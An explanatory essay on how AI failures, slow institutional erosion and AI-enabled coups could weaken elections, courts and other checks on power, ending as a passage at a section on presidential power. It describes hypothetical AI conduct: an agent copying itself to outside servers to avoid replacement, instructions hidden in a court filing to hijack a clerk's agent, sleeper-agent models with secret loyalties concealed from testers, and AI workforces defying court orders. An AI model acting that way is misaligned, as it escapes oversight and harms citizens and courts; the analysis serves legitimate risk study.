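# How failures of advanced AI could weaken elections, courts and other checks on power

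## Democratic and judicial checks, AI failures and causal chains

Democracies limit their rulers' power through elections, courts, legislatures, auditors and similar institutions. These are checks on power because they can stop, correct or remove the people who hold it. Researchers in AI safety and political science have recently begun to ask whether failures of advanced AI could weaken these checks. They mostly use "advanced AI" to mean general-purpose systems, which write text and software, imitate voices and faces, and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. The outcomes they fear range from a forged recording that tips a close election to a government that takes extra powers after an AI accident and then keeps them.

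Such accounts describe causal chains in which one failure makes another event more likely and, some steps later, a court or an electorate can do less than it could before. Judging them takes some political science, to know what the checks do and how they fail, and a little probability.

### Vertical and horizontal accountability

Political scientists classify checks on power by the direction of control. Vertical accountability is the power of voters to remove a government, and horizontal accountability is the power of courts, legislatures, auditors and other parts of the state to investigate and punish it. *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies* (O'Donnell, 1998) used the distinction to describe countries, many of them in Latin America, that held reasonably fair elections but whose presidents treated every other branch of the state as a nuisance. Vertical accountability existed in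 those countries but was limited, because elections come only every few years and a voter has one ballot to judge everything a government did.

Horizontal accountability depends, in O'Donnell's words, on agencies that are "legally empowered--and factually willing and able" to act against other parts of the state. An auditor with full legal powers can do little if the president can dismiss her, or if nobody in her office understands the accounts or the software that produced them. O'Donnell also noticed that such agencies seldom succeed alone. After an auditor finds missing money, a prosecutor has to bring charges, and in major cases the outcome depends on a judge or on a legislature willing to impeach. Damage to the courts therefore also weakens agencies that nobody attacked. For the same reason, O'Donnell feared encroachment more than corruption. Encroachment, in which one part of the state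 takes over the lawful authority of another, can end a democracy rather than just weaken it as corruption does.

Journalists and civic groups don't fit well under either vertical or horizontal accountability, since they can expose a minister but cannot punish one. Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova (2020), in *Constraining Governments*, put them in a third category, diagonal accountability, and scored all three kinds for 177 countries and territories from 1900 to 2016. The three can improve at different times. In South Africa, horizontal accountability began to improve in 1984 with reforms from above, and diagonal accountability in 1990 with the release of political prisoners, but vertical accountability reached higher scores only after the 1994 elections. The three can also move in opposite directions. *Delegative Democracy Revisited*, a later reply to O'Donnell, describes Latin American democracies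 where horizontal accountability seems to have grown stronger while vertical accountability eroded. A claim that AI will "weaken democracy" is therefore too broad to test unless it names the check that AI would weaken.

### What a court needs

*Federalist 78* (1788), the essay in which Alexander Hamilton defended the judiciary of the proposed US constitution, explains why a court is a fragile check. Judges command neither the army nor the budget, and have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". They cannot act on their own initiative, so somebody must bring them a case. They also need the executive to carry out their decisions and the losing side to obey.

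Ombudsman Malta's *Rule of law*, a summary of current European standards, lists practical conditions for bringing a case: people must be able to afford a court, get legal aid, and receive a decision within a reasonable time. They must also know that they have grounds for complaint. A family that loses a benefit because of a software error cannot challenge that error if it never learns that software made the decision.

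Judges depend on documents, recordings and testimony that other people produced. When forgeries are cheap to make, a court may believe a fake, or a guilty party may persuade it to disregard a genuine recording as a probable fake. Checking evidence takes time and money even when it succeeds, and a ruling on an election that comes a month late may have no effect.

Of the things courts need, political scientists have studied independence the most. *Assaults on Judicial Independence under the Pretense of Modernization* (2025), which examines Venezuela, counts a high court as independent when it decides cases by its own sincere view rather than simply adopting the government's position. It separately measures the independence of lower courts and court packing, the appointment of judges for political reasons, sometimes by adding seats. The best test of a government's obedience to courts is whether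 it complies with important rulings it dislikes, because compliance with rulings it likes is not evidence of obedience. In *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025), the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, likewise asks whether some mechanism makes public authorities comply when a court finds that they have broken the constitution. The Commission adds that since 2016 technology has begun to affect assumptions behind the older standards, including the accountability of individual human decision-makers.

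The judicial part of the index by Lührmann and colleagues consists of four indicators, two for the independence of courts and two for compliance with their rulings. None measures whether cases reach a court or whether the evidence there is sound. An AI failure that harmed only the evidence could leave all four scores unchanged, at least for a while.

### Coups and democratic backsliding

A democracy can lose its checks suddenly or slowly. It loses them suddenly in a coup, when soldiers or other members of the state elite illegally oust the head of government, or in a self-coup, when an elected leader suspends the constitution, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) found that both had become rarer since the Cold War. She counted five self-coups in the 1990s, but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

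A process that Bermeo named executive aggrandisement had become more common. An elected leader stays in office and weakens the checks on executive power one by one, through legal channels. Each change goes to a vote, or a freely elected official lawfully decrees it, so its supporters can present it as the people's will. Turkey is her main example. In a 2010 referendum, voters approved some two dozen constitutional changes, and the president gained the power to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges. Within six months, more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters backed President Rafael Correa's plan for a constitutional assembly. The assembly then forced Congress into permanent recess and took over its work.

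Opponents struggle to rally people against this kind of decline because it involves no single outrage. Changes to electoral districts or to how judges are appointed look technical, and the judges and journalists who object look like they are protecting their own interests. Some of the old institutions also needed reform, which makes bad intent hard to prove.

Bermeo's term "backsliding" also covers coups, but many later writers reserve it for the weakening of democratic institutions by those in office, usually step by step and often by legal means. The narrower sense is more useful for tracing causes because it separates two very different patterns. Bermeo's finding about coups also needs updating, since Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, note a resurgence of military coups in the Sahel. They count 44 countries becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005,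 but this count is broader than backsliding because it includes autocracies that grew harsher.

Democratic decline does not always end in collapse. *Democracy in Trouble* pairs countries where elected leaders dismantled democracy with similar ones where democracy survived. Leaders in both groups used much the same tactics against the media, civil society and the judiciary, and those who failed had usually made serious policy blunders or miscalculations that cost them their office. Anyone who claims that an AI failure "would lead to" the end of judicial independence has to account for these cases, in which determined leaders attacked the courts but democracy survived.

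### Four kinds of AI failure

An AI failure can be a malfunction, misuse, an escape from human control, or harm from the combined effect of many systems that each work as intended. Some invented cases show the differences.

AI failures include malfunctions and misuse. Suppose an election office uses an AI tool to compare the voter roll with the register of deaths, and 9,000 living voters are dropped from the roll because the tool confuses people who share a name. The tool has malfunctioned. In a case of misuse, the tool works as designed but someone uses it to do harm. For example, a minister's aide might clone a judge's voice and publish a fake confession of bribery a week before the judge is due to hear a case against the minister.

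Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself over many steps, runs a ministry's payments. When staff try to replace it, it escapes human control by copying itself to outside servers and continuing to move money. Nobody can stop it without closing down the state's whole payment system. To illustrate the combined effect, suppose 200,000 citizens each use a well-behaved AI assistant to write an honest, well-argued complaint to the ombudsman. The backlog grows to four years, delaying the one complaint that would have exposed a corrupt contract.

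Other reports link malfunctions and loss of control more closely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, counts loss of control among the malfunctions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats a malfunction as necessary for any loss of control. The distinction still matters for checks on power. Officials who discover the faulty voter roll can switch off the tool and restore the names. After an escape, regaining control is extremely costly or impossible by the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, so a court may issue a valid order that nobody can carry out.

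The kinds also overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, but acknowledges that many of more than 1,600 documented risks fit no single category. It also notes that misuse can trigger misbehaviour by the system itself. For instance, a litigant could hide instructions in a court filing that hijack the AI agent a clerk uses to summarise it.

The flooded ombudsman is the easiest case to overlook, because no engineer would find a fault in it. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems can pose serious risks to institutions even when they are helpful, harmless and compliant with policy in every interaction. It describes an institution as a loop in which people send in votes, petitions and lawsuits, officials and judges process them, and the results go back to the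 public as rulings and explanations that people can contest. In one example of how AI can break this loop, an agency invites public comments and verifies every sender's identity, so fake accounts are not a problem. Its staff have always taken a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cared and knew the subject. When everyone has an AI ghostwriter, length and good arguments no longer show that. The agency then misreads the public even though every letter is genuine, and better-behaved models would not fix the problem.

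The damage from any kind of AI failure depends on where it happens. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) cites scholars who hold that technology undermines elections only through its interaction with the political and social environment. For example, a faulty voter roll that would be an embarrassment in a country with quick, trusted courts could result in a stolen election in a country without them.

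### Chains, links and the product rule

A chain is a sequence of events that leads from an AI failure to a weakened check. A link is one step in the chain, where one event makes the next more likely, though seldom certain.

The faulty voter roll can serve as an example. Call the events A, B and C:

- A: before a close election, the tool wrongly strikes thousands of eligible voters off the roll.
- B: no court restores them before polling day.
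- C: the missing votes keep in office a government that would otherwise have lost.

At B a horizontal check has failed, and at C a vertical one. The probability that all three happen is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

If an analyst puts the three factors at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, none of which is far-fetched, their product is 0.06, or about one chance in seventeen. Adding two more steps, in which the surviving government packs the constitutional court (0.5) and the packed court then refuses to hear a challenge to the next election (0.5), lowers the probability of the whole story to 1.5 percent. An added step can never make the story more probable, though it adds detail and usually makes the story more gripping.

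The word "given" matters because earlier events can change the probability of later ones. Suppose courts in this country miss an election deadline in one case out of twenty. That everyday rate of 0.05 is the wrong number to multiply, because event B follows a mass error that officials discovered in the last week, when every court is swamped. A similar problem arises when safeguards resemble each other. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that agents built on the same underlying model may fail in the same way, although evidence from deployed systems is still limited. If court staff check the disputed roll with a tool built on the model that made the mistake, they may well get the same wrong answer. Such common causes, and feedback from later events to earlier ones, make real calculations harder than this one.

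Multiplying the probabilities of each step also gives the chance of only one chain. If a court could be weakened in ten ways, each with a 2 percent chance and no two able to happen together, the chance that one of them happens is 20 percent. So a critic who shows that one chain is improbable has not shown that a weakened court is improbable.

Disputes about loss of control have the same structure. The *International AI Safety Report* names three conditions that must all hold for it to happen: AI systems have the capabilities to undermine human control, they have a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity. Someone who accepts two of these conditions but thinks the third very unlikely will rate the overall risk low, while someone who finds all three fairly likely will rate it higher. The report attributes experts' disagreement about the risk to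 their different views on these conditions, which suggests debating each one separately.

### Four labels for the evidence

A number for a link is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and the evidence on AI risks is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* finds robust data for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For others, especially those that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Four labels show what kind of support each link has.

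| Label | What supports the link | What would change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | In at least one documented case an AI failure led to the next event, and someone traced the connection | An investigation finds that the next event had another cause |
| Observed in comparable cases | The same step followed a similar cause without advanced AI, such as a fault in ordinary software | The step follows an AI failure (up to observed), or the older cases turn out to differ in a way that matters (down) |
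| Shown in experiments | Researchers produced the step under controlled conditions, with people or with AI models | The step occurs in real use (up to observed), or other teams cannot repeat the result (down) |
| Argued only | Someone has given reasons but no data | An experiment or a documented case appears |

In the longer version of the voter-roll story, the re-elected government packs a court. That step would count as observed in comparable cases, because Turkey's government did something close to it without AI playing any part.

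A causal link counts as "observed" only when there is evidence that one event caused the other, not just that it came first. If a forged recording of a candidate circulates and the candidate loses a week later, both events may be beyond doubt, but the link between them is not observed until someone shows that the recording changed enough votes to cause the loss.

Comparable historical cases and experiments can both provide evidence for a link in a causal chain, and neither kind of evidence outranks the other. The historical cases involve real judges under real pressure but not the technology, while laboratory experiments include the technology but usually test volunteers who have nothing at stake. The case for a link is stronger when both kinds of evidence support it.

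The labels describe the kind of evidence for a link, not its probability. An observed link may occur only once in ten thousand elections, and a link that is argued only may be close to certain once the event before it has happened. A chain takes the label of its weakest link, so if four steps are observed and the fifth is argued only, the claim that the first event leads to the last is also argued only. Years without an incident are evidence about probability. If thousands of election offices use such matching tools through several elections, and the courts correct their mistakes in time every time, an analyst should lower the estimated probability of the step from A to B but leave its label unchanged.

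## Theories of slow institutional erosion

Several recent theories describe a slower process than the voter-roll chain, which begins with one failure that an investigator could identify and date. According to these theories, the ordinary use of AI in thousands of offices over many years could leave elections and courts in place but less able to control anyone, without any single event mattering much. Most of the links in these theories are supported only by argument, so their value depends largely on how well the reasoning answers objections.

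### Many small harms and a modest shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. In the familiar version, a very powerful AI system causes the catastrophe in one decisive event. Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller AI-related harms weaken economic, political and social systems until a modest shock causes a collapse. Greenhouse gas emissions also do their harm by accumulating, since no single emission changes the climate much.

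The argument borrows from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect each other. In this account, a disturbance, such as a bug in a widely used model, spreads to other systems that depend on the model, and feedback makes it larger. Past some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. In one of Kasirzadeh's feedback loops, a government expands AI surveillance, citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken.

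An invented scenario set in 2040 shows how the harms might combine. Forged media have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. The scenario makes the hypothesis easier to picture, but it is not evidence that real harms would reinforce each other this way.

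A court can stop working long before civilisation collapses, so someone who finds the collapse Kasirzadeh describes far-fetched can still accept the earlier steps, in which democratic institutions lose their resilience.

Kasirzadeh doesn't try to say where the threshold lies, but a toy calculation shows what the hypothesis requires. Suppose a country's institutions start with 100 points of resilience. Each year AI-related harms remove 8 points, while reforms, new staff and experience restore 5. After 20 years 40 points remain, and a crisis that removes 50 points, which the country would have survived at the start, is now fatal. If repair rises to 8 points a year, the damage doesn't accumulate. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether AI damages institutions faster than they can repair themselves.

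Optimists can point out that societies adapted to the printing press and the internet by developing new procedures and forms of oversight. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that institutions may now have only years to make changes that used to take decades. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that when AI concentrates wealth, it weakens the political organisations that would have to repair the damage. But their draft also describes a quick repair. In 2024, when deepfake advertisements impersonating public figures spread on social media in Taiwan, the country convened 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms to discuss what to do. A law based on their proposals passed with support from several parties, and impersonation ads fell by 94 percent within a year. One success with a narrow problem doesn't establish how fast institutions generally adapt, but it shows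 that they can sometimes do so quickly.

The hypothesis also makes years without visible failures harder to interpret, because resilience can fall before anything goes wrong. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to disprove. Researchers could test it by measuring resilience directly, for instance by tracking how long courts take to correct official errors or how often governments obey rulings they dislike. If these measures hold steady as AI use grows, the hypothesis becomes less plausible.

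### States that no longer need their citizens

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that people lose influence over institutions as AI replaces the human work those institutions depend on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) develops the thesis for the economy, culture and the state. The process can occur without a rogue AI or conspirators, so the thesis differs from theories about deliberate seizures of power.

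Elections give governments a visible reason to serve the public. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that governments' need for people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police may matter even more. They cite Charles Tilly, who argued that this need drove states to develop more inclusive and responsive institutions. A ruler who wants skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on guards who can refuse orders.

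AI could make states less dependent on their people in several ways at once. If AI systems do most of the economy's work, tax revenue comes from the profits they generate, and a government loses less when its citizens are poor or badly educated. If autonomous weapons and automated surveillance replace soldiers and police, no soldier or police officer is there to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The government may also be able to predict a protest and stop it early. If AI systems draft and interpret laws, fewer officials use their own judgement, and the law may become too complicated for people to understand unaided. States would accept these changes because they increase efficiency and because they fear falling behind rivals that automate first.

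According to the thesis, elections would continue but decide less. Ministers would still win office by vote, then turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. Governments would also find it easier to roll back civil liberties, since they would have less to fear from strikes, unpaid taxes or mutiny.

Kulveit and colleagues expect courts and oversight boards to survive too, but to struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy, partly because reviewing those systems may take yet more AI. Their thesis also adds to Hamilton's old worry that judges rely on others to enforce their rulings. When people staff a government office, a few will usually refuse to defy a judge. Software won't refuse unless someone designs it to, so replacing those people with AI could remove support that judges hardly knew they had.

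Kulveit and colleagues think that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would only shift the problem to the relationship between citizens and the state. Citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them, so it would gain leverage over the people who are supposed to control it.

When Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, wages and other pay for labour had made up around 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, so that figure did not yet show the predicted loss of economic leverage. The main evidence that lost leverage weakens checks on power comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of broad taxation. According to research summarised by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, these states consistently have weaker democratic accountability. But Kulveit and colleagues use them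 as an analogy and don't test how well it fits. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, although it also kept taxing its people heavily and needing their work. There is no ideal test case, because no established democracy has yet stopped needing its people.

The history behind the thesis is also not fully settled. The essay *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* accepts that industrial work, taxation and war gave ordinary people many ways to gain leverage by refusing to cooperate, but notes that no single accepted theory explains which of these developments caused democracy. If rights also had other causes, such as changing ideas about who deserves a say, the loss of economic leverage would not necessarily undo them.

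People may keep their rights after they lose the leverage that won them. Pensioners can't strike and don't serve in the army, yet democracies let them keep the vote. A sceptic could answer that pensioners live among workers and soldiers, many of them their own children, who would object if pensioners lost the vote. Automation might weaken everyone at once, including the people who would otherwise object.

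Kulveit and colleagues claim only that taking rights away becomes easier, not that anyone will try. Bermeo's cases show that elected leaders sometimes do. The remaining disagreement is about what stops them. Automation may matter little if judges and voters stop them through legal powers alone, but it matters a great deal if judges and voters succeed because police, civil servants and taxpayers might otherwise stop cooperating. *Democracy in Trouble* finds that leaders who failed had usually made serious mistakes. This fits both views, since a mistake brings a leader down only if someone can still force him out.

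At best, the evidence that losing leverage weakens checks on power comes from comparable cases. Only argument supports the claim that AI will cause this loss of leverage, so the overall claim that AI will weaken checks in this way also rests on argument alone.

### Seven failure modes in a loop

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues look more closely at individual institutions, treating each as a loop of public input, official processing and feedback to the public. In a working draft from March 2026, they name seven ways AI could break this loop. For each, they consider what difference alignment (training models to behave as their developers intend) would make.

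| Failure mode | What goes wrong | If every model is well aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | People who rely on a few similar models draw on a narrower range of ideas | Current alignment methods are part of the cause |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that aim to please harden the views their users already hold | Current methods are part of the cause, though less flattering models would help |
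| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap, plausible submissions exceed what officials can read | The problem persists |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content costs far less to produce than to check | The problem persists, though refusals to impersonate people help a little |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how a system reached a decision | Reliable explanations would solve part of the problem |
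| Normative centralization | Governments take on developers' values along with their models | The problem arises because alignment works |
| Power concentration | Institutions come to depend on AI providers more than on citizens | The problem persists |

Power concentration is close to gradual disempowerment. The draft adds a reason why recovery may be harder than in the past. People who lost economic power could once use protest or the threat of unrest to win some of it back. But AI could weaken their economic, ideological, military and political leverage at the same time.

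Of the theories of slow erosion, congested bureaucracy, unauditable authority and normative centralization are the most directly relevant to checks on power. Congested bureaucracy concerns submissions such as appeals and records requests. Writing them takes effort, which has kept their number low enough for staff to read them. With AI, one person can produce thousands of distinct, well-written submissions with almost no effort, and agencies often have a legal duty to process whatever arrives.

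Even honest people then have a reason to send more submissions. The draft compares the result to a congestion game, a situation in game theory where users of a shared resource slow each other down. Suppose an office reads submissions in random order. A group that sends ten instead of one is more likely to be read early. But once every group sends ten, each gets the same share of attention as before, and the queue is ten times as long.

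Public offices have become congested with requests even without advanced AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local election offices so many records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert substantial staff time from running elections to retrieving documents. Large numbers of AI-written filings and comments have followed.

Much of the harm to accountability may come from how agencies defend themselves against a flood of requests. Filters strict enough to stop the flood will also turn away real citizens. Agencies may also introduce complicated forms, charge for faster handling, or seek exemption from their duty to answer whole classes of request. A company with lawyers can deal with these obstacles more easily than a family that has lost a benefit.

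Officials can use AI to sort the incoming material, but the software then influences who gets a hearing, and any bias in it would affect thousands of people in the same way. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues prefer redesigning the channels. On some platforms people vote on short statements instead of sending letters, and some governments consult randomly selected panels of citizens. Both are harder to flood, as long as the organisers can confirm that participants are real people. Better alignment wouldn't help here, just as it wouldn't help the flooded ombudsman.

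Unauditable authority concerns decisions that nobody can properly examine. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2026) imagine a taxpayer billed $100,000 in back taxes. When she contests the bill, she learns a new AI system found the debt. The government doesn't know exactly how the system reached the figure but assumes it makes no calculation errors.

A judge reviewing a tax decision needs to know what information the tax office used, which rule it applied and why the rule fits the taxpayer's situation. Human officials can hide their reasons, but a court can question them under oath. A model can generate an explanation, but the explanation may not match the process that produced its answer, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues find no reliable way to check. They add that a system can make millions of decisions, compared with a caseworker's hundreds, which is far too many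 to review one by one. Trade secrets and contracts may also prevent auditors from examining the model at all. Regulators face the same obstacles when they have to prove how a company reached a decision.

Auditors can estimate an automated system's error rate however many decisions it makes, which weakens the argument from volume. An auditor who rechecks 2,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds 100 of them wrong can put the error rate at about 5 percent, give or take one percentage point, whether the system made a hundred thousand decisions or a hundred million. In this respect, a single automated system may be easier to audit than forty caseworkers with different habits. However, the auditor still needs access to the files, and a taxpayer can't learn from a low error rate whether her own bill is wrong.

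AI could also take over some of this checking. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues object that a human must at some point understand and trust the AI that does the checking. Alignment research could help by making models' explanations more faithful, but a court would still need access to the model to benefit from this.

Normative centralization is about who chooses the values that a government's software applies. Developers of the most capable models write documents, called constitutions or model specifications, that set out what a model should refuse and how it should treat sensitive subjects. Most countries can't train such models, so a ministry that buys one to help draft policy also gets the developer's choices.

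Governments already depend on foreign infrastructure such as SWIFT, the messaging network for international bank payments. A government that loses access to SWIFT notices at once, but it could miss a slight tilt in how a model presents the options for land reform. The people who wrote the model's constitution were not elected, and no legislature approved it, so this influence is subject to neither vertical nor horizontal accountability. The same can be true in the developer's home country. Better alignment would not fix this, because the model is already doing what its constitution prescribes.

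Governments can give a model their own instructions, retrain it, or use their own computers to run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think these defences against a developer's default settings are limited because a few suppliers control the hardware, buyers tend to take the easiest option, and somebody still has to decide whose values to use. One option is to let the public decide. In research they cite, representative groups of citizens wrote constitutions for AI models, and the resulting models did about as well on safety measures as those with developer-written rules and showed less bias. The draft describes no case in which a developer's default settings changed a government decision, so it supports the link to weakened checks on power by argument alone.

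### Weak institutions and cheaper participation

Hartzog and Silbey, two law professors at Boston University, make the strongest claim, calling AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" even when people use them as intended. By institutions they mean the shared norms that guide a field such as law or journalism, rather than organisations such as courts and newspapers. Norms last because people practise them, teach them and argue about them. They argue that when staff hand their work to AI, they lose skills and have fewer chances to object to bad decisions. Staff also deal less with each other, which erodes the trust the institution depends on. For instance, a judge who adopts a sentence proposed by software no longer has to work out why it should be ten months rather than three years. The law may also stop adapting, because the software learned from old decisions.

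The evidence for these theories consists mostly of examples. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration reported that the agency's AI system, Elsa, had made up studies. In a survey, 42 percent of people who had received sloppy AI-generated work said they saw the colleague who sent it as less trustworthy. These harms are real, but the examples are far from enough to show that AI destroys institutions.

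Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, has replied that AI should be compared with the alternatives people actually have, since someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. Paul Horwitz, who discusses the exchange in a 2026 review for Jotwell, adds that respect for institutional roles was declining well before generative AI, and that AI is speeding up the decline. His main example is from 2020, when reporters at the *New York Times* revolted against the editor of the opinion pages, a separate department, and the publisher gave way. Hartzog and Silbey partly agree, since they cite the political scientist Robert Putnam's finding that Americans began withdrawing from community life in the last third of the twentieth century.

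Earlier weakness may explain both an institution's adoption of AI and its loss of public trust. For example, underfunding may lead a court to adopt AI in a hurry and also make the public trust it less. A researcher who looked only at the software and the distrust would then wrongly blame the software. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of underfunding, researchers would have to compare similar courts that adopted AI at different times. Hartzog and Silbey argue from examples rather than from such comparisons.

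*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) gives more room to the possible benefits. This survey of the research, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 as *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy*, covers effects on what citizens know, on how elections and government work, and on democratic principles such as accountability. Summerfield and colleagues worry that officials will weaken accountability by blaming AI when a policy fails. An airline has already tried something similar, arguing that its chatbot was a legal entity responsible for its own decisions. Voters can't sensibly punish a minister if they don't know whether the minister or a machine made the choice.

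But Summerfield and colleagues also expect AI to help people learn their rights and navigate state bureaucracy and legal processes. It may improve public debate as well. In one experiment, a model suggested more civil wording to Americans arguing about gun control. Participants accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and the conversations improved.

The evidence on fact-checking is more mixed. ChatGPT agreed with human raters on about 70 percent of more than 20,000 news items. In a separate study, people were as likely to believe and share items ChatGPT had flagged as false as those it had verified. Today's models are far more capable than those studied, so the 70 percent figure is out of date. The second result is harder to dismiss, because better accuracy helps little if people ignore the fact-checker.

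The easier participation that Summerfield and colleagues welcome also congests bureaucracies. A tenant who uses AI to write an appeal she could not have written alone helps a check on power work. If thousands of tenants do the same, the tribunal will need more staff, or AI that helps it decide cases faster without lowering the quality of its decisions. Legislatures and ministries control the funding for this, and a government that dislikes scrutiny has good reason to let the backlog grow.

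## Theories of power seized with the help of AI

Some theories concern people who deliberately use AI to try to remove a check on power, for example by cancelling an election or defying a court. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for other people's help, which has long been an obstacle to seizing power.

### Why coups need accomplices

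A president who wants to cancel an election needs officials to close the polling stations, police to disperse the crowds, and soldiers who will at least stay in their barracks, and any of them can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues start from the same dependence on people, but they describe it disappearing slowly without anyone planning it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask what one ambitious person or small group could do once it is gone.

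Whether soldiers refuse to join a coup depends on more than their conscience. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting each other, so they join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the generals already support them. Or they summon the senior officers, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others support it. A tenth of an army can win this way against a majority that privately opposes the coup.

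The plotters then need the rest of society to keep working. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because discontent was so widespread. With sufficiently capable AI, a new regime could replace the people who won't cooperate.

Singh's thesis also weakens the argument a little. If soldiers act more on expectations than on conscience, their ability to refuse orders protects democracy less than it seems to, and a machine programmed to ignore radio proclamations might be harder for coup plotters to win over than a colonel, though much depends on who programs it. Davidson thinks mature democracies are already fairly safe from military coups but less safe from elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power, so an elected leader's control of the machines is the more urgent worry.

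### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought names an AI workforce loyal to a single leader as one of three risk factors. A president could, for example, spend several years replacing election staff, police analysts and part of the army with AI systems that put the president's instructions first. Facing defeat, the president could then postpone the election, citing a security threat. If the constitutional court ordered the vote to go ahead, the electoral office's systems would not print ballot papers. Armed robots would clear the main square, and AI systems would run the trains if railway workers went on strike.

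Davidson notes that under current US law it might be legal to program military robots to follow the commander in chief. A president could therefore build such a force openly, without breaking any law until they used it.

This route assumes AI that can replace officials and soldiers rather than just assist them. Some checks would fail well before that point. A government with automated ministries and a human army could defy many court orders. If a court told it to restore a family's benefits, for example, it could leave the payments switched off in its software. It could still be unable to cancel an election, because clearing protesters from a square takes robots or willing police.

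Opponents of an openly loyal AI workforce have time to sue, legislate or vote against it, but they would get no warning of a secret loyalty. A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its lawful users. Forethought considers leaders inside AI companies the most likely source, especially once they have replaced their researchers with AI and no colleague is left to notice. A chief executive could tell these systems to build the loyalty into the next model, which would build it into its successors. Ministries and armies would eventually buy these models.

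Davidson thinks 10 percent of AI systems being disloyal could be enough to seize power if the other 90 percent respond to a constitutional crisis by doing nothing. On the night of a lost election, the disloyal systems might seize the army's communications and surround the parliament. A court could declare this illegal within the hour, but the forces that should obey it would not act because no orders would reach them.

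This route requires AI that can do most AI research by itself and hide a loyalty from outside testers. The plotter also has to trust this AI, even though it has learned to deceive everyone else. There is some experimental evidence that AI can hide a loyalty, because researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a trained goal until they can act on it. Only arguments, not experiments, support the claim that the loyalty could then survive several generations of models and reach an army's weapons.

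The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful systems. A small group might control AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking. Leaders who dismantle democracies usually do it through a long contest with courts, legislatures and opposition parties. Davidson cites Venezuela, where the advantage shifted more than once. A president with exclusive access could ask the AI which clause permits postponing an election, which judges might retire early and which opposition faction would accept a deal. The opposition would have to respond with weaker tools. The government might eventually cancel the election or hold one it can't lose.

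A quicker way to seize power is to hack the autonomous weapons that the army already owns. That would take AI that is far more capable than the best human experts and well ahead of everyone else's. Forethought thinks this could happen once AI systems improve themselves. The legal campaign doesn't need such advanced AI or so long a lead. It is hard to judge how much a better adviser would help, since the leaders Bermeo describes managed with human lawyers. But a good adviser could prevent blunders like those that usually undid the failed leaders in *Democracy in Trouble*.

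The risk factors reinforce each other. Exclusive access to advanced AI could help a president plan a workforce of loyal AI systems, or help a chief executive hide a system's loyalty from auditors. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10 percent, a figure he calls "very made up". *Pathways to collapse*, an essay on how AI could destabilise governments, treats seizure from inside the state as more theoretical than attack from outside, in part because states keep their surveillance capabilities secret. Ghana and similar cases show that rulers depend on cooperation, but no case shows AI removing that dependence, so the full sequence from loyal machines to a cancelled election rests on argument alone.

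### The unitary artificial executive

A president might gain much of the same control without a coup. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by a law professor who once worked at the US Justice Department, argues that AI could enlarge presidential power through five mechanisms that fit existing constitutional law. Rozenshtein thinks today's tools, or those of the next few years, are enough for this.

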